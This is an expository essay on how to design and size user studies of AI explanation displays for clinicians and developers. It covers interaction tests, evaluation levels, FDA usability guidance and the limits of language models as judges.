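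The researchers should recruit by role, choosing clinicians who would use such a system at work and working developers from outside the team that built it. They should then give everyone short tests of both medical and AI knowledge. If developers get more from the chart, the reason could be their task or their training, and the test scores help to separate the two. Giving a random half of the clinicians the developers' task of looking for faults would separate them more reliably. Giving developers the clinicians' task would make little sense, since few developers could decide which patients need an urgent review.

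*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) followed part of this design. It compared SHAP with a simpler method on a cancer-risk calculator, using separate samples of medical students and members of the public, but no developers. The simpler method, Occlusion-1, resets one input at a time to a healthy patient's value and records how far the prediction moves. Participants saw a SHAP chart, an Occlusion-1 chart or the Occlusion-1 scores as text. Comparing the two charts isolates the effect of content, and comparing the Occlusion-1 chart with the text isolates the effect of format. The SHAP chart and clinical text in the invented study differ in both, so its researchers could not tell whether the clinicians liked the content or the format. Rago and colleagues also asked participants how well they understood the explanations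 and tested their comprehension. They sorted their fictional patients into sets of similar risk so that nobody had to judge the same patient twice.

Even small changes to a display can distort a comparison between groups. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 140% longer to read a new kind of graph than an ordinary heat map. Adding interactive arrows to the graph cut their response time by 30% and raised their accuracy by 30%. If developers had seen the version with arrows and clinicians the version without, the effect of the arrows could have been mistaken for a difference in expertise. Small differences in the introduction each group receives can cause the same problem.

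An evaluation needs to include some wrong AI predictions, often a larger share than in real use. If a model errs in 10% of cases, a test with 20 patients will contain only about two errors. Researchers can include more errors and then weight the results to match the real error rate. Suppose an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by 5 points when the model is right and lowers it by 10 when the model is wrong. In a test where half the predictions are wrong, the explanation lowers average accuracy by 2.5 points, but at the real error rate it would raise it by 3.5. The weighted figure is only approximate, because people who see many errors may become more suspicious of the model.

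The study also needs a condition in which participants see the prediction without an explanation. Adding a condition with random explanations, as in the second fraud-analyst experiment, tests whether the content matters at all. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) recommends a more demanding comparison with explanations written by people. A chart may help a doctor more than no explanation but less than two sentences from a colleague. Each participant can work under all the conditions if their order is randomized and each condition uses different patients.

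### How many people to recruit

A preference within one group requires fewer people than an interaction. When everyone rates both formats, the number needed in one group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where d is the smallest average difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of each person's difference between the formats, a measure of how much people vary. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. If d is 0.5 points and s is 1, n is 31.4, so the study needs about 32 people.

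An interaction is a difference between two groups' averages, and each average has its own random error. This doubles the number of people needed per group, so detecting an interaction of 0.5 points would take about 63 clinicians and 63 developers. Detecting one of 0.25 points would take about 252 in each group. With eight people per group, as in the Dutch interview study, an interaction would have to be about 1.4 points for an 80% chance of detection. These figures assume a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate from a pilot study should replace that assumption. If the standard deviation were 1.5, even the test within one group would need 71 people.

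Researchers should analyse the groups separately to learn what helps each one, but only the interaction test can support a claim that the groups differ. Suppose a study tests 32 people in each group, and both groups really prefer the text by 0.5 points. Each group's test has an 80% chance of detecting this preference, so in 32% of such studies (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) only one group would show a significant preference. The researchers might then report a difference between professions that does not exist.

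Asking everyone to rate ten charts makes each person's average steadier, but the sample is still 32 people, not 320. One doctor's ten ratings all reflect that doctor's tastes, so the analysis has to treat them as related.

### Three levels of evaluation

Few teams can afford to run the full study for every new chart. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation that differ in cost and in how closely they resemble real use.

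Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. At this level, domain experts and developers can't substitute for each other. Doshi-Velez and Kim write mainly about domain experts, but they also argue that an evaluation should match the claim it supports, so a chart meant for debugging must be tested with developers who are debugging. They allow experts to do a simpler or partial version of the task to save time and attract more volunteers. For example, a cardiologist might judge one decision from a consultation without working through the whole consultation.

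Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks that lay people can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say which change to the input would alter it. These tasks suit general questions, such as which formats people can follow under severe time pressure. Lay people can stand in for doctors or developers, and the two professions for each other, only where the answer requires neither medical nor technical knowledge. A test with almost any participants can show that readers misread which way a bar points, but it takes medical knowledge to object that creatinine is a strange reason to expect a brain injury. Students and crowd workers are therefore useful for finding confusing displays, but less useful for choosing between clear ones.

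Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants and scores explanations by a formal measure, such as how few inputs they mention. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or measure. They also accept it when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical. But a measure that worked with developers may fail with clinicians. The German cardiologists ranked the rule with two laboratory values last because many found it too simple, although it would have scored very well on brevity.

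Doshi-Velez and Kim also hypothesize that tasks in different fields may call for similar explanations. A nurse preventing an error at the bedside and a moderator checking a social media post both have to decide quickly about one case, whereas a scientist may have days to study a model. If they are right, a developer with ten minutes to decide whether to switch off a failing system may need much the same explanation as an emergency doctor. This is another reason to define the groups by task as well as by profession.

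### Tests for medical devices

Lago and colleagues' framework for medical devices tests explanations for consistency, plausibility, fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and usefulness, in that order. An explanation is consistent if it changes little when the input changes slightly. Researchers can run the first three tests on existing data, but only medical professionals can show whether an explanation is useful, so testing usefulness last keeps poor explanations from taking up their time. A scorecard records the results, along with the intended audience, the task and known failures. The framework sets no pass marks because a suitable threshold depends on the application. Lago and colleagues did not run the usefulness test on their own mammogram example.

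They wrote the framework for end users, and it tests plausibility before fidelity, but debugging should use the opposite order. They describe a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by using patient information in the background of the image, much as the wolf classifier used snow. A heat map that highlighted this background would fail the plausibility test, so nobody would go on to test its fidelity, and the developers might never see the explanation that exposed the flaw.

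The framework is research by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not an official requirement. The FDA's general advice on usability testing, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user population. Populations are distinct if they perform different tasks with the device, or if they differ in ways likely to affect how they use it, such as knowledge, experience or occupational specialty. By this definition, the nuclear medicine specialists and oncologists who saw the cachexia display would probably count as two populations.

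A device's developers would normally not count as a user group, because under the guidance manufacturers should not use their own employees as test participants, except in rare cases where all the users are employees. But a hospital data scientist who maintains the system after purchase might count as a user, because the guidance includes maintenance staff as an example of a separate role.

The guidance also recommends that testers observe whether people complete critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm, instead of relying on their opinions. Participants should not think aloud during the final test, because people don't do that in normal use. Their training should match what real users will get, and some time should pass before the test, since people forget. A briefing immediately before the first case, like the one in the UK pilot, could therefore make a chart seem easier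 to use than it would be on a ward a month later. The guidance treats speed as a measure of success only where it matters clinically, whereas Lago and colleagues would count any faster decision as a sign that an explanation is useful.

Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems. If one user in five misreads a chart, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of 15 will misread it, but the chance falls to about 54% for a mistake that one user in 20 makes. Comparing preferences takes far more than 15 people per group. With the figures used above, groups of that size would give only a 28% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.5 points. A device's makers could therefore meet the recommendation without learning whether two professions need different explanations.

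The current version, FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, dates from August 2026. The agency still expects tests with representative users from each distinct population, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). Research Collective lists the changes as new definitions, a shorter documentation section and the removal of an appendix, so the advice on 15 participants appears unchanged.

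These are recommendations, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. In May 2026, FDA (2026) announced separate guidance that relates the usability information in a marketing submission to the device's risk. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that manufacturers had not always known which devices needed test results. The new guidance calls for validation testing in submissions it classifies as Category 3. FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has its own appendix on usability evaluation. It was still a draft when Henry and Forton (2026) described it in February.

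### Language models as judges

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have asked language models to judge explanations instead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, compared GPT-4o and a smaller model, Mistral, with 38 people, mostly researchers and students. Each judge was shown a LIME explanation, similar flowers or no explanation, named the species of six iris flowers, and rated what they saw on five qualities, including usefulness. The researchers collected 38 sets of answers from each model to match the number of people.

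People and models both rated the two kinds of explanation higher than no explanation. People did not significantly favour either kind, but GPT-4o rated the two differently on all five qualities and Mistral on four. Both models' accuracy also differed significantly from people's in every condition. GPT-4o was about as accurate with an explanation as without one, so its accuracy could not show whether an explanation helped. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can assist human judges but cannot yet replace them.

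GPT-4o's 38 sets of answers also varied much less than those of 38 people. The F statistic compares the differences between explanations with the variation among answers about the same explanation. For usefulness, F was 29 for people and 5,790 for GPT-4o. On a five-point scale, a value that high means GPT-4o gave almost the same ratings every time. Its answers were closer to one opinion repeated 38 times than to a sample, so using them in the sample-size formula would give false confidence.

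The experiment doesn't provide direct evidence about clinicians or developers, because Wang and colleagues didn't recruit either as a group. All the explanations also pointed to the correct species, so the experiment couldn't test whether the models would detect a misleading one. Both models are now old, and newer ones may match human ratings more closely. Even a model that matched them perfectly would predict only people's ratings, not whether a doctor with two minutes to spare would read the explanation, or follow it when the prediction was wrong.

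Language models can still check a draft for missing units or unclear labels before experts see it. They may also take over some debugging. If they do, a test of whether an explanation helps a model find planted faults involves a real user, but it is not evidence about human developers.

### People with two roles, and too few experts

Some people belong to both groups, such as the clinician who was product owner of the Norwegian application, or doctors who write their own models. Researchers can assign them to a group based on their task in the study, record their knowledge of both fields, and check whether the results change when they are excluded. Researchers should not count the same person as an independent member of both groups.

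People who are both domain experts and developers can also help separate the effect of the task from the effect of knowledge. Suppose a doctor who builds models finds a chart useful for debugging but not on a ward round. Her knowledge is the same in both settings, so the difference must come from the task.

The shortage of experts is a more serious obstacle. Having everyone use both formats reduces the number needed. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.5 points takes about 32 clinicians when each sees both formats, compared with about 126 when each sees only one. Shorter tasks and recruitment from several hospitals would also help.

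Extra developers can make up for missing clinicians, but only to a point. The table shows how many developers a study would need to detect the same interaction of 0.5 points.

| Clinicians | Developers needed |
|---|---|
| 63 | 63 |
| 50 | 85 |
| 40 | 146 |
| 32 | about 1,660 |

With 31 clinicians, no number of developers would make the comparison precise enough, because the uncertainty about the clinicians' average would already be too large. A team that can find only 12 clinicians should report what those 12 did, with the uncertainty, and make no claim about how clinicians differ from developers. Adding 100 students and calling the whole sample "users" would make the estimate more precise, but it would not be an estimate about clinicians.

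### Does tailoring explanations help?

Separate groups make sense only if differences between people affect how they respond to explanations. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) ask whether tailoring explanations to personal characteristics is worthwhile. They recruited 149 people online to check comments that a model had labelled toxic or non-toxic, showing them LIME scores for the ten most important words. They looked for links between participants' characteristics (age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits) and their engagement, trust and understanding.

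Only age and openness to new ideas were reliably related to actual understanding, which the researchers tested with questions worth up to 15 points. Older people scored slightly lower, by about two points for every 30 years of age. More open people also scored lower, but Nimmo and colleagues warn that their short questionnaire does not measure openness very well.

Experience with AI made no difference, but the study was unlikely to detect one because participants' experience varied so little. On a scale from 0 to 10, none rated their experience above 6, and about 95% rated it between 1 and 4. They all did the same task, which the researchers chose because it required no specialist knowledge. The results therefore concern differences among lay people and do not show whether a developer and a doctor need different explanations. Nimmo and colleagues suggest that lay users may be more alike than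 different, and urge researchers to study larger groups first, such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators.

Their findings are a good reason not to divide clinicians further by personality. They also support testing how well people understand a system instead of asking them, because how well participants thought they understood it had almost no correlation (0.01) with their test scores.

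### When one group is enough

Researchers can pool all participants when the question does not depend on role, such as whether people can read a chart's labels. They can also pool people with different job titles who have the same task and similar relevant knowledge. For example, a study of how software engineers and data scientists debug one model may not need two groups.

Researchers sometimes need evidence that the groups respond alike, and a non-significant interaction is not enough. With 15 people per group and a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error for the interaction is about 0.7 points, so even a result of zero would not rule out a substantial difference. With 63 people per group, the margin is about 0.35 points. A result near zero would then justify pooling the groups if the researchers had decided beforehand that differences below 0.5 points do not matter.

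Pooling is also fairly safe for choosing between two formats when both groups prefer the same one. If clinicians prefer the text by 1.2 points and developers prefer it by 0.4, the text wins with any mix of participants, although the size of its lead depends on the mix.

If a hospital can provide only one display for everyone, it could weight each group's average rating by that group's share of the real readers. If 90% of them are clinicians, the ratings in the invented study favour the text over the chart by 4.13 to 3.13. But this method counts every reader equally, and a developer who finds a fault may protect many patients. Before dropping the chart, the hospital should check whether developers find fewer faults without it.
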